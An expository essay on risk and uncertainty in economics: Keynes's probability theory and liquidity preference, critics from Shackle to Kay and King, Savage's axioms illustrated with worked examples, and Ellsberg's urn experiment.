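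The effect then spreads to people who have nothing to do with building factories. In Keynes's example, the public spends nine-tenths of its income on consumption and saves the rest. If investment is £100 million, income has to be £1,000 million for saving to match it. If investment falls to £80 million, income falls to £800 million, the level at which people again save only as much as firms invest. A £20 million cut in investment therefore reduces income by £200 million, and shopkeepers and shoemakers lose their jobs too. The economy partly corrects itself, because people need less money for transactions when there is less business, which leaves more for nervous savers to hold and brings interest rates down. But Keynes thought that this correction came late and to an uncertain degree.

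Keynes believed that if the future were calculable, liquidity preference would be steady, interest rates would fall sharply as soon as incomes dipped, and the economy would normally have full employment. Dow likewise writes that if people could quantify all risk, hardly anyone would want an asset that earned nothing.

That conclusion is too strong. Holding money is not in itself evidence of unmeasurable uncertainty, because it can make sense even when every probability is known. Suppose someone knows that the £100 bond has an even chance of falling to £90 within a year and otherwise will not change. The expected loss on the price is £5 and the interest is only £4, so this person can expect to do better with cash.

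Keynes seems to have recognised that both probability and weight were involved. *Whither Keynesian probability?* (Zappia, 2016) quotes his correspondence with Hugh Townshend, a civil servant and former pupil whose comments on the *General Theory* he valued. In December 1938 Keynes told Townshend that he was inclined to connect the risk premium with probability and the liquidity premium with weight. The liquidity premium was a payment for "an increased sense of comfort and confidence". In the bond example, known odds alone explain why the person prefers cash. Finding the effect of weight would require comparing two people who think the odds are the same but have very different amounts of evidence for them.

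### Had Keynes changed his mind since 1921?

The economist Joan Robinson belonged to the Cambridge circle that argued over the *General Theory* while Keynes was writing it. In *What Has Become of the Keynesian Revolution?*, Robinson (1974) recalled that his friends sometimes had trouble getting him to see the point of his revolution, and thought he finally got it "into focus" in the 1937 article. She took the point to be a change from rational choice to decisions based on guesswork or convention.

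Brady (2019), in *What Keynes Stated in 1937, As He Had Stated in 1921*, calls this interpretation a fabrication. He finds the same discussion of uncertainty in chapter 12 and in the *Treatise*, and stresses that Keynes never recommended the 1937 article to Townshend. Brady is right that most of the discussion is in chapter 12, as the copper mine and the conventions show. But he also argues that Keynes meant only that we do not know about the far future. This fits Keynes's examples of the copper price and the wealth-owners of 1970, but not that of the European war, which Keynes did not date and which began two and a half years later.

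According to Dow, scholars now generally accept that Keynes's economics continued his work on probability. The Townshend letters are good evidence for this. In July 1938, seven years after yielding to Ramsey, Keynes still wrote that "on my theory of probability" the probabilities themselves are not numerical, quite apart from their weight. He added that in millions of cases people can't even rank the alternatives by preference. The letters fit Runde's view that Keynes gave up the logical relations but kept probabilities without numbers, although Keynes does not say in the quoted passages what he then thought a probability was.

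*Boole, Ramsey and the Keynes-Townshend exchanges on subjective probability* goes further, arguing that Keynes accepted Ramsey's betting method in the special case where the evidence is complete and its weight is 1, and that with less weight his probabilities were generally intervals. Keynes's two urns in the *Treatise* are a counterexample to the second claim, because the probability of drawing a white ball was exactly 1/2 for both urns and only the weight differed. Low weight often accompanies a probability with no exact numerical value, but does not cause it.

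In the *Treatise*, Keynes briefly allowed that a walker with no better reason could decide by caprice whether to take an umbrella. By the late 1930s he had come to think much of economic life was like this. He wrote to Townshend that people often face many alternatives, none of them demonstrably more rational than the rest, and that they choose from habit, instinct, desire or will. Hirai (2002), in an article on the *Treatise* and Keynes's memoir "My Early Beliefs", connects this change with the chaos in Europe after the First World War, which made Keynes more sceptical of human rationality. *Keynes, Ramsey and Pragmatism* traces part of chapter 12 to Ramsey's philosophy, but denies that Keynes accepted measurable degrees of belief.

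Both sides can quote Keynes because he mostly addressed different questions in the two books. In 1921 he asked what the evidence supports, and in 1936 and 1937 he asked what people do when it supports very little. He could keep his answer to the first question while working out an answer to the second. Scholars are still studying the connection. Cingolani, in *The Treatise on Probability and Keynes critique of "the classics"*, a 2026 conference paper, calls the *Treatise* arguably the most important of Keynes's major works and uses its logic to explain his quarrel with earlier economists.

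### One throw of a die

In the 1940s and 1950s the English economist George Shackle took the idea further than Keynes had. He argued that probabilities don't help someone making a crucial, one-time decision. A probability gives the share of many trials that will succeed, but a person who has staked everything on one trial will not get the average result.

Shackle's best-known example concerns a Test match, an international game of cricket. Suppose the captains throw a die to decide who bats first. If it shows a one, Australia will bat first; otherwise England will. Shackle asked whether we can give any meaningful answer to "Who will bat first?" except that we do not know.

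Ellsberg replied in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that most of us could give a better answer: "We'll bet on England; and we'll give you good odds." England bats first on five of the die's six faces, so the fair odds are 5 to 1 in its favour. Ellsberg also asked whether an Australian captain who wanted to bat first would be indifferent between needing an ace and tossing a coin. Even for a single match, the captain can prefer a chance of 1/2 to one of 1/6.

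This settles the example, and Keynes would have readily agreed, since a die is no more uncertain than roulette. Ellsberg drew a wider lesson, much like Ramsey's. The statistics of dice affect the odds we offer, but the bet gives "England is more likely" its meaning. If people's bets on events without statistics were consistent with one another in the right way, much of what Knight called unmeasurable would be measurable, though Ellsberg did not believe that such bets always are consistent.

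Shackle's positive theory deserves more attention than his example of the die. He replaced probability with "potential surprise", the degree to which an outcome would astonish us. Neither an ace nor another face would surprise us on a single throw, so both have zero potential surprise, and the measure doesn't capture the difference in odds that matters to the Australian captain. But it has an advantage when nobody can list all the outcomes. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a person who thinks of a new possibility must take some probability from the old ones. Potential surprise has no fixed total, so the old values can stay the same.

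Zappia reports that decision theorists took Shackle seriously for a while. At Christmas 1950 the American economist William Baumol wrote to him, "Will the irrelevance of probability features for such decisions never be understood?" Baumol later sided with Shackle's opponents. Shackle had no organised group behind him and never compared his axioms with Savage's, but some later work on beliefs without probabilities adopted his rules.

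### Arrow, Friedman and Lucas

Kenneth Arrow's *Alternative Approaches to the Theory of Choice in Risk-Taking Situations* (1951) reviewed the field across economics, philosophy, mathematics and statistics. In a passage that Ellsberg quotes, Arrow wrote that Knight's uncertainties seemed to have "surprisingly many of the properties of ordinary probabilities", and that it was not clear how much was gained by distinguishing them from risks. He added that people reacted to these uncertainties much as other writers said they reacted to risks.

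Arrow had a point, because Knight had said that the distinction made no difference to conduct in a single isolated case. But Knight needed the distinction to explain profit, because a firm can treat its losses as a fixed cost only if it knows their rate, even if every manager reacts to both kinds of uncertainty in the same way.

Friedman, a former student of Knight's, was blunter in his 1962 textbook. In a passage that Bhide quotes, he wrote that he had not referred to Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty because he did not think it valid. Following Savage, he wrote that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

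Friedman's "as if" is close to Keynes's, since both men thought that people without a scientific basis for probabilities act as though they had calculated them. Friedman thought the source of a person's probabilities did not matter to the theory. Keynes thought it mattered a great deal, because beliefs copied from other people collapse at the same time. An economist can always describe a panic afterwards by saying that everyone's probability of a slump jumped from 5 to 50 per cent. That description may be consistent, but it doesn't explain why so many people changed their minds in the same week with so little news. Friedman could fairly answer that Keynes's "animal spirits" did not predict when the panic would happen either.

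The Chicago economist Robert Lucas accepted the distinction between risk and uncertainty but drew the opposite conclusion from Keynes. Hodgson (2011), in *The Eclipse of the Uncertainty Concept in Mainstream Economics*, quotes his 1977 statement that "in cases of uncertainty, economic reasoning will be of no value." Lucas was writing about business cycles. He thought booms and slumps were similar enough for people to learn the frequency of events from past ones, so economists could treat them as risk. Hodgson quotes him alongside Arrow, who remarked that without measurable probabilities "no theory can be formulated for this case".

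Keynes's 1937 article counts against Lucas's later claim that economic reasoning has no value under uncertainty. It reasons about why people who can't calculate the odds want cash, why interest rates then rise, and why building stops. Keynes said he was explaining why output fluctuates, and his theory doesn't predict when confidence will fail. Whether such a theory has any value depends on how much one wants economics to predict.

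To measure how far economists had dropped the idea, Hodgson searched ten leading journals for articles that contained "uncertain" or "uncertainty" along with the name of Knight or Keynes. The share rose to about 7 per cent in the 1940s, fell to between 3 and 4 per cent in the 1960s, and later fell to about 2 per cent. Hodgson blames the spread of mathematics and the demand for predictions, since uncertainty that cannot be measured is hard to put into a model. The timing fits his explanation, but the figures probably exaggerate the decline, because economists cited Keynes less and less in general and the search would have missed articles that discussed the idea without naming either man.

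Zappia adds a more personal explanation. In a lecture in early 1949, Savage mentioned that one might derive personal probabilities from axioms. Tjalling Koopmans was in the audience. He directed the Cowles Commission, a research group that wanted to make economics more mathematical, and he called a seminar on the idea for the next morning. Savage resented this because he had not yet had time to work on the idea himself. Nobody took up Shackle's ideas that quickly.

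### Is the past a sample of the future?

The American economist Paul Davidson spent much of his career defending Keynes's idea of uncertainty against this consensus. *Paul Davidson (1930-2024) and the Founding of Post Keynesian Economics* (Galbraith, Palley and Vernengo, 2024) credits him with preserving Keynes's ideas when they were out of fashion. He argued that economists rely on a hidden assumption, the "ergodic axiom", that people can know the future by examining the past (Pilkington, 2012, *Paul Davidson*, an interview).

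The term "ergodic" comes from the study of random processes. A process is ergodic if the averages over one long history match the averages over all the histories that might have happened. Throws of a die are ergodic, so a gambler can learn from a long record of throws what to expect of the next ones. Davidson thought many economic processes are not ergodic. If the chance of a slump depends on laws, technologies and habits that people keep changing, a century of data may no longer apply. Davidson (1991) argued in *Is Probability Theory Relevant for Uncertainty?* that under such true uncertainty, people's behavior may differ systematically from what expected utility theory implies. He used this to explain long-lasting unemployment, the demand for cash, and the importance of contracts that fix wages in money.

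This is a good answer to Lucas, in whose models people have to learn the odds from experience. It is a much weaker answer to Friedman, since a degree of belief doesn't have to be based on a frequency. A process can also be nonergodic when everyone knows all the probabilities. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once to choose between two bent coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time, and then tosses the chosen coin for ever. Before the choice, every later toss has a 1/2 probability of heads. Yet the proportion of heads in any one history will approach either 90 or 10 per cent. So "nonergodic" and "unmeasurable" are different ideas. *Third contribution to the ergodic/nonergodic critique* (2016), part of a long exchange with Davidson, uses a simple model to argue that ergodic processes lack many of the properties Davidson's approach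 gives them.

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 revived the quarrel. Zappia describes a dispute over a book by Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer. Joseph Stiglitz, another Nobel laureate, thought that uncertainty gave "little insight" into the causes of the recession, and Davidson answered that Stiglitz had not understood Keynes. Dow sides with Davidson. Lenders and regulators had trusted models that treated risk as measurable, and when Americans began to default on mortgages, people realised how little they knew and rushed for cash. This is very like the mechanism Keynes described in 1937. But the crisis also fits a simpler explanation, that the models had merely set the probability of default too low. Lenders would have been just as surprised, so the crisis alone can't show whether there was a correct probability to find.

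### Radical uncertainty

The economist John Kay and Mervyn King, who was governor of the Bank of England during that crisis, revived the older view in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*. They had already written in *Embrace radical uncertainty* that "Keynes and Knight were right, and their opponents wrong", and that the opponents won partly because a world of probabilities was convenient for mathematics.

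In *Radical Uncertainty*, an article that summarises the book, Kay answers Ramsey's Dutch book argument by saying that sensible people do not bet on most things. He neither knows nor cares which horse will win the 2025 Ascot Gold Cup, and no bookmaker can profit from his ignorance. A stranger who offers you a bet probably knows more than you do, which is a good reason to refuse. Kay thinks the rational response to uncertainty is usually to say "I don't know". He recommends asking "what is going on here?" instead of assigning probabilities, then forming a story about how things are likely to go and choosing a plan that will survive if they go otherwise. Banks lacked such a plan before 2008. They returned "surplus" capital to their shareholders because it looked inefficient, and then had too little when they needed it.

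Kay is right about the bets, since Ramsey's argument doesn't apply to people who decline to trade. But people can decline a bet on a horse much more easily than a decision about a pandemic, because a government that buys no masks has made a choice, even if it says it doesn't know.

Kay uses the pandemic as his main example. In their book, published in March 2020, King and Kay warned that "we must expect" an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. Kay nevertheless holds that it makes no sense to ask for the probability that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019. King and Kay say that attaching probabilities to all such events leads to "spurious precision". An exact figure would certainly have been spurious, but an outbreak in Wuhan in one month was clearly less probable than an outbreak somewhere in the world within twenty years, and "we must expect" implies that the second was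 rather probable. Keynes allowed comparisons of this kind in 1921, and a health ministry could have used them. Anyone who wants a plan that is robust to surprises also has to decide which surprises justify the expense of preparing for them.

Kay also calls it meaningless to say that Philadelphia has a 0.7 probability of being the capital of Pennsylvania, because either it is the capital or, as is the case, another city (Harrisburg) is. This objection rules out reading the probability as a frequency, but Ramsey's degrees of belief were meant for exactly such cases, and Kay himself is willing to say that Philadelphia is "likely" to be the capital.

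Kay quotes Keynes's 1937 passage at length and stops at "We simply do not know." The next sentence, about behaving as if we had calculated, would have complicated his case. He and King also stretch the idea of uncertainty too far. Kay wrote in Prospect (2018) that Knight and Keynes thought we could barely even describe the things that might happen, and a review in Law & Liberty accordingly explains uncertainty as an "unknown unknown". But one of Keynes's examples was a European war, which everyone in 1937 could describe. Kay makes much the same point about the pandemic, which he says people could have imagined.

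Reviewers disagreed about the book. Pundit's *Radical Uncertainty* welcomed it as a serious critique of economics by two people with practical experience. Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) objected that the book spent 500 pages attacking only a narrow, axiomatic approach to decisions. It granted that economies are not dice games, but argued that dice teach us about economies in the way that paper aeroplanes teach us about aerodynamics. That is a fair defence of simple models, but Keynes's complaint was about people who forget that their models are simple.

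In *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, Bhide is less concerned than Kay and King about whether people express their opinions about one-off events in numbers, which bookmakers do all the time. He is interested in missing information and the disagreements it causes. Bettors can look up the record of a horse that has raced often, but if a horse has never raced, they have to rely on its pedigree, its gait and gossip from the stables, and one bettor will take the gossip seriously while another ignores it. Betting markets depend on such disagreements, but the same kind of disagreement can stop a new business, because its founder has to convince investors and customers who interpret the same limited evidence differently.

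Bhide complains that Savage's theory leaves out mistakes and disagreements. This is unfair as a description of the axioms, which allow two people to assign quite different probabilities to the same horse winning. But the axioms don't explain how one person might persuade the other. Bhide also concedes that no data can confirm or refute Knight's claim that profit requires uncertainty, because it follows from how Knight defined the two words, and nobody can measure either one.

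## Savage's axioms: when consistent choices imply a probability

Ramsey assumed that people maximise expected utility, and inferred their degrees of belief from their choices. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, assumed much less. He stated seven postulates about a person's preferences, without using utility or numerical probability, and proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if they had both.

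Savage took his view of probability mainly from de Finetti and his treatment of utility from von Neumann and Morgenstern. He derived probabilities and utilities together from preferences alone, without using de Finetti's bets in money, von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries with known chances, or Ramsey's coin.

### States, acts and consequences

Savage's first example is a cook making an omelette who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

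| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

Each column is a state, a description of the world that includes everything relevant to the decision. Each entry is a consequence, which can be anything that may happen to the person. Each row is an act, which assigns a consequence to every state. An event is a set of states. If the cook had a dozen doubtful eggs, there would be 4,096 states, and the event "exactly one egg is rotten" would contain twelve of them.

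If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, Savage divides both the good-egg state and the rotten-egg state into one where it does and one where it doesn't, which makes four states. If one decision may lead to another, he treats the whole plan as a single act, for example "break it into the bowl and, if it is rotten, have toast".

### Three postulates about choice

Suppose someone offers the merchant of 1937 prizes that depend on whether a European war begins within ten years.

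| | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on war | £100 | £0 |
| Bet on peace | £0 | £100 |
| Cash | £40 | £40 |

Savage's first postulate requires preferences to form a complete ordering. Given any two acts, the merchant must prefer one or be indifferent, and his preferences must not form a circle. If he prefers the bet on peace to the cash, and the cash to the bet on war, he must prefer the bet on peace to the bet on war. Savage wrote that a circle in his own preferences made him as uncomfortable as a contradiction in his beliefs, and that he never found it difficult to reverse one of the preferences.

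Savage introduced the second postulate, the sure-thing principle, with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting to find out. The formal version compares acts that have the same result in some of the states, and it does not mention what the person knows.

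| | War by end of 1941 | War in 1942–47 | No war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £0 | £100 | £0 |
| C | £100 | £0 | £500 |
| D | £0 | £100 | £500 |

If there is no war, A and B both pay nothing, while C and D both pay £500. In the other two columns, C is the same as A and D is the same as B. A merchant who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D.

The third important postulate (Savage's fourth) is that the size of the prize must not affect which event a person prefers to bet on.

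| | War by end of 1941 | War in 1942–47 | No war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £0 | £100 | £0 |
| E | £1 | £0 | £0 |
| F | £0 | £1 | £0 |

If the merchant prefers A to B, he must prefer E to F. Savage conceded that people might think harder about a large prize and so change their minds. He dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no time or effort.

The sure-thing principle does not produce probabilities by itself. Machina and Siniscalchi explain that a person can satisfy it while valuing the same prize differently in different states. For example, the merchant might value a gas mask more in war and a seaside holiday more in peace. An observer who looked at only one of these prizes would misjudge which event he thought more likely. The postulate about prizes rules out such reversals.

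### From a ranking to a number

Savage finds out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering a prize and seeing which event the person would rather bet on to win it. In his example, a man is about to open a brown egg and a white egg, and can win a dollar by picking one that turns out to be good. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it more likely to be good. Savage also promises to exchange both eggs for good ones afterwards, so the man has no other interest in the result.

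The postulates give this ranking the properties that "more likely than" should have. The complete ordering lets the person compare any two events and rules out cycles, and the postulate about prizes keeps the ranking the same whatever the prize. The sure-thing principle ensures that adding a third event to both sides doesn't change the order. If the merchant thinks an early war more likely than a late one, he must also think "early war or no war" more likely than "late war or no war".

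A single choice still proves little. Ellsberg gives the example of someone indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails. That person may think the two equally likely, or may only be comparing the worst results of the two bets, which are the same.

A ranking also isn't enough to determine numbers, as Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed. Savage added a postulate that lets a person divide the states very finely. Suppose the merchant thinks a late war slightly more likely than an early one, and he tosses a coin, not necessarily a fair one, twenty times. The tosses can produce 1,048,576 sequences of heads and tails. Whichever sequence we name, he should still think a late war more likely than "an early war or this exact sequence". If he doesn't, he can toss the coin more times.

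From this, Savage proved that the states can be divided into any number of equally likely pieces. If there are *n* pieces and it takes about *m* of them to match an event's likelihood, the event's probability is about *m*/*n*. As the pieces get smaller, this fraction settles on one number, and no other assignment of probabilities fits the person's ranking. Savage acknowledged that Keynes would reject this postulate, because it implies that the numbers capture every difference in likelihood.

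In practice, a box of 100 numbered tickets is enough, as long as the merchant doesn't care which ticket a prize depends on. We offer him a choice between £100 at the end of 1947 if a European war has begun by then, and £100 on the same day if a ticket drawn from the box is one of the first *k*.

| Winning tickets (*k*) | The merchant prefers to bet on |
|---|---|
| 10 | war |
| 20 | war |
| 21 | the tickets |
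| 30 | the tickets |

His probability of war is between 0.20 and 0.21, and a box of 1,000 tickets would give another decimal place. Both bets have the same prize, so it doesn't matter how much he values an extra pound, though it would if we asked him to name a price. Machina and Siniscalchi describe a simpler proof, published by Anscombe and Aumann in 1963, which assumes from the start that people can choose among gambles with known chances. Savage did not need known chances, because in his theory the tickets are equally likely only if the merchant treats them that way.

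Once the events have probabilities, we can use them to measure utility, much as Ramsey used his coin. Savage said he had virtually copied this part from von Neumann and Morgenstern.

### What the theorem says

*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), a physics paper that draws on the theorem, states it exactly: a person's preferences satisfy all seven postulates if and only if there is a unique probability for every event and a bounded utility for every consequence such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they were in Ramsey's method.

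"Bounded" means that utilities have an upper and lower limit, so no consequence is infinitely good or bad. Savage and the mathematician Peter Fishburn discovered only after the first edition that the postulates imply bounded utilities. Savage was comfortable with this, noting that people sometimes speak of immediate death as infinitely bad, but nobody who would cross a street to greet a friend acts as if it were.

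Like Ramsey's laws of consistency, the theorem does not show that the probabilities are well founded. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* notes that "quite arbitrary assignments" of probabilities are compatible with the axioms. The merchant's brother could read the same newspapers, give war a probability of 0.8 and satisfy every postulate too.

Savage accepted this disagreement. He expected that a large body of shared evidence would bring most people's opinions close together, but noted that for any programme of observations fixed in advance, some people's opinions would start too far apart for it to reconcile them. Repeated coin tosses can easily supply such evidence. The merchant and his brother can observe the decade from 1937 only once, and by the time they learn whether war breaks out, it will be too late to move the goods. So Savage, like Ramsey, did not refute Keynes's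 claim that the evidence supplies no calculable probability of a European war.

### Savage changes his mind

Savage found that he had violated the sure-thing principle himself, although it looks obvious in the businessman's case. The French economist Maurice Allais had devised two choices between gambles. In the first, a person can have $500,000 for certain (gamble 1), or a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing (gamble 2). In the second, the person can have an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 (gamble 3) or a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 (gamble 4). Many people choose gambles 1 and 4, and at first Savage did too.

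He then imagined that a draw from 100 tickets would decide all four gambles.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks. On the other eleven tickets, gamble 1 pays the same as gamble 3, and gamble 2 the same as gamble 4. Savage decided he would rather have $500,000 outright than a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000, so he kept gamble 1 and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. He felt he had corrected a mistake. He compared himself to a man who is about to add a $93.85 radio to the price of a new car, then realises he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

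*On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that the principle requires only that the two choices match. Keeping gamble 4 and switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2 would have been just as consistent.

A defender of the original choices can object that the two $0 entries for ticket 1 are not the same consequence. Someone who wins nothing in gamble 2 may be bitterly disappointed after having a 99 per cent chance of at least $500,000, while someone who wins nothing in gamble 4 probably expected that result. Savage's broad definition of a consequence seems to allow disappointment to count as part of it, in which case the principle no longer applies. But a person who redescribes every awkward choice in this way can never violate the principle. Savage recognised that such reinterpretations can save the theory by making it a tautology, and thought that no fixed rule could determine when they go too far.

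Choosing gambles 1 and 4 doesn't mean that a person lacks probabilities, since Allais stated all the chances. Machina and Siniscalchi describe a 1992 theorem by Machina and Schmeidler that derives probabilities without the sure-thing principle by strengthening the postulate about prizes. If the merchant would rather have the better of two prizes on an early war than on a late one, he must have the same preference for any two prizes, whatever he receives if there is no war. A person who satisfies this and the remaining postulates has a probability for every event but need not maximise expected utility. The case for numerical probabilities therefore doesn't require the sure-thing principle that Savage defended, though the common choices about Ellsberg's urns violate the strengthened postulate as well.

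### Must every two acts be comparable?

The hesitant merchant would sell a ticket on war only for much more than he would pay for one. Offered a choice between betting on war and drawing from the box of tickets, he might prefer the bet on war when up to 10 tickets win and the draw when 30 or more win. Between those numbers, he can't say which he prefers. The procedure therefore gives only a range for his probability of war. Savage's theorem can't show that he ought to have a single number, because its first postulate assumes that he can compare the two bets.

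Savage considered letting some pairs of acts be incomparable. He granted that this would seem to express people's feelings of indecision, but conjectured that it would be "a blind alley", making the theory much less powerful and only slightly more realistic. He added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the matter, and later theorists undertook one.

The assumption covers far more than the choices people face. Every way of assigning consequences to states counts as an act, even one that gives the cook a six-egg omelette when the sixth egg is rotten. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends this by arguing that we can add options without forcing any change in the person's original preferences. That is true, but the person may still be unable to make the comparisons that the added options require.

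A better defence is that people have to choose in the end, and the hesitant merchant will pick a bet if we insist. But if he picks haphazardly, he may bet on war when 25 tickets win and on the tickets when only 15 do, and no probability fits both choices. He could avoid this by deciding to switch at 20 tickets and sticking to it. His choices would then imply a probability of about 0.2, but that number would come from his decision to be consistent, and he could just as well have settled on 15 or 25 tickets.

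### Small worlds

Taken literally, Savage's theory requires a person to choose, once, a plan for the rest of life that covers every possible state of the world. He called this "utterly ridiculous", and said that nobody could even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. People therefore have to apply the theory to "small worlds", which leave out most distinctions. The omelette problem is one, because it ignores the weather and any consequences after breakfast. Savage could not say how to choose a small world, and thought it might be a matter of judgment and experience.

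Something treated as a consequence in a small world is usually still uncertain. Savage imagined a man called Jones choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The value of the convertible depends on whether he gets his holiday in the sun, and the value of the money depends on inflation and his family's health, even though all three outcomes look certain.

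Savage proved that a small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still give different probabilities from the larger world it simplifies. Suppose the merchant, considering everything, gives war a probability of 0.4, and £100 is worth 100 units of utility to him in peacetime but only 50 in wartime, when there is less to buy. The bet on war is then worth 0.4 × 50 = 20. A bet on *k* tickets can pay out in war or peace, so each ticket is worth (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100)/100 = 0.8. The merchant is therefore indifferent between the bet on war and a bet on 25 tickets, and we conclude that his probability of war is 0.25. His choices among these bets would not reveal the error, because a man who gave war a probability of 0.25 and valued £100 equally in war and peace would make the same choices.

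The obvious remedy is to describe the consequences more fully. When someone objected that a person going on a picnic might prefer a bathing suit to a tennis racket only if there is water nearby, Savage would answer that the consequences are things like a refreshing swim, not ownership of the suit. For the merchant, they would have to be "£100 in wartime" and "£100 in peacetime". But then the postulates require him to compare acts that give him £100 in wartime if there is no war, which is at least as strange as the possible worlds Ramsey needed.

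Savage thought the danger of being misled was remote, but he could not find a practical test for it and called this a reason for caution. He was most confident about lotteries, because the number on a ticket normally affects nothing else in a person's life. A war affects nearly everything, so although Savage could promise the man with two eggs a pair of good ones whatever happened, nobody can make the merchant a similar promise about Europe.

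### Sure and unsure beliefs

Suppose a person thinks that all 32 sequences of five coin tosses are equally likely, but also thinks that four or more heads are more likely than heads on both of the first two tosses. Six sequences contain at least four heads and eight begin with two heads, so these opinions conflict. Most people would give up the second, because they feel surer of the first. Savage's theory requires the person to change at least one of the opinions but gives no guidance about which. He complained that he knew of no method, including his own theory, that could make the difference between "sure" and "unsure" opinions less vague.

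Savage credited Max Woodbury with the main objection to representing the difference by giving probabilities to probabilities. If the merchant thinks the right probability of war is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the average is 0.2, and he will bet on war just like someone who feels sure of 0.2. Knight's two judgments reduce to one number in the same way. In a note to the later edition, Savage called it "tempting" to represent an unsure belief by an imprecise probability.

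The theory does capture some of the difference when people learn more. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss. One knows that his coin is fair, while the other knows that his always lands the same way, but not which way. After one head, the first person still gives heads 1/2 on the next toss, while the second gives it 1. But if there is only one toss, they will make the same bets. Keynes's two urns differ in weight in much the same way, and Savage's theory allows no difference between them for someone betting on a single ball.

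The precision of his theory also troubled Savage. The postulates implied that he could determine his probability of a Democrat becoming the next president to any number of decimal places, although he knew it only roughly. He did not think it was safe to compare this problem to the inexactness of most scientific theories, because his theory was a code of consistency rather than a set of predictions.

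### Advice or description

Savage thought the postulates could be read as a description of how people choose or as a standard for choosing. He considered the description crude but sometimes useful, like the assumption that people believe whatever follows logically from their other beliefs. He was mainly interested in using the postulates to "police my own decisions for consistency". Like a mistake in arithmetic, a choice that breaks a postulate does not refute the rule.

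This defence creates a problem for anyone who wants to infer beliefs from behaviour. Friedman's "as if" and an observer's calculation of the merchant's implicit odds both work only if the postulates describe what people do. If the merchant ought to follow the postulates but doesn't, the observer can't use the theorem to infer a probability from the merchant's choices.

Savage also thought the advice was open to challenge. He asked readers to consider how they would react if they noticed themselves violating a postulate. He wrote that someone who still held preferences that conflicted with the sure-thing principle after thorough reflection would have to abandon or modify the principle.

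## Ellsberg's urns: reasonable choices that fit no probability

Savage had asked his readers how they would react if they noticed themselves violating one of his postulates. Ellsberg put the question to some of the leading decision theorists in America, using bets on which he expected many of them to violate the postulates. He devised the bets while he was a fellow at Harvard, and in *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision* (Ellsberg 2001), the doctoral thesis he finished in 1962, he recalled showing them to Savage in February 1958. *Between Worlds* (Moscati and Zappia 2024) describes the rest of his career, in which he advised the American government on the command of nuclear weapons and, in 1971, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

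By the late 1950s many economists doubted that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty made any difference to what people do. Ellsberg pointed out that nobody could confirm or refute this without an agreed way to measure degrees of belief. Knight had not supplied one, but Savage later did, by inferring probabilities from a person's choices among bets. If those choices break Savage's postulates, and the person still prefers them after thinking it over, an observer cannot infer probabilities for the events they bet on. That gave "unmeasurable uncertainty" a meaning that a few bets could test. The choices had to survive reflection because Savage had claimed only that reasonable people would want to obey the postulates once they had thought about them.

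### Two urns

Imagine two urns that each contain 100 balls. The known urn has 50 red and 50 black balls. The unknown urn also has only red and black balls, but the number of red ones could be anything from 0 to 100. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on, and nothing if you don't. Ellsberg asked four questions:

- If you draw from the unknown urn, would you rather bet on red or on black?
- If you draw from the known urn, would you rather bet on red or on black?
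- If you have to bet on red, which urn would you rather draw from?
- If you have to bet on black, which urn would you rather draw from?

Typically, people did not care which colour they bet on in either urn. But most preferred the known urn, whether they were betting on red or black.

No probabilities fit those last two answers. Let *p* be the person's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, and *q* the probability of drawing red from the known one. Preferring the known urn for red means *q* > *p*. Preferring it for black means 1 − *q* > 1 − *p*, or *q* < *p*, which contradicts the first inequality. The proof doesn't assume that *q* is 1/2, so it holds even if the person doubts the count of balls in the known urn. How much the person values money doesn't matter either, since every bet has the same prize.

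A small minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which leads to the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed. Others were indifferent between the urns, and their answers fit a probability of 1/2 for each colour in both urns.

Ellsberg found that many people still preferred to bet on red from the known urn when it had only 49 red balls and 51 black ones, so they were not merely using the known urn to break a tie between bets they considered equally good. When he let people see a small sample from the unknown urn, for example two red balls and two black, they became somewhat less reluctant to draw from it, but would still pay much less to do so than to draw from the known urn.

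Ellsberg wrote that these results directly contradicted Knight's remark that a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls must bet as if the chances were equal. Knight was right that such a man will treat the two colours alike, but wrong if he meant that the man would value the bet as highly as one on a known even chance.

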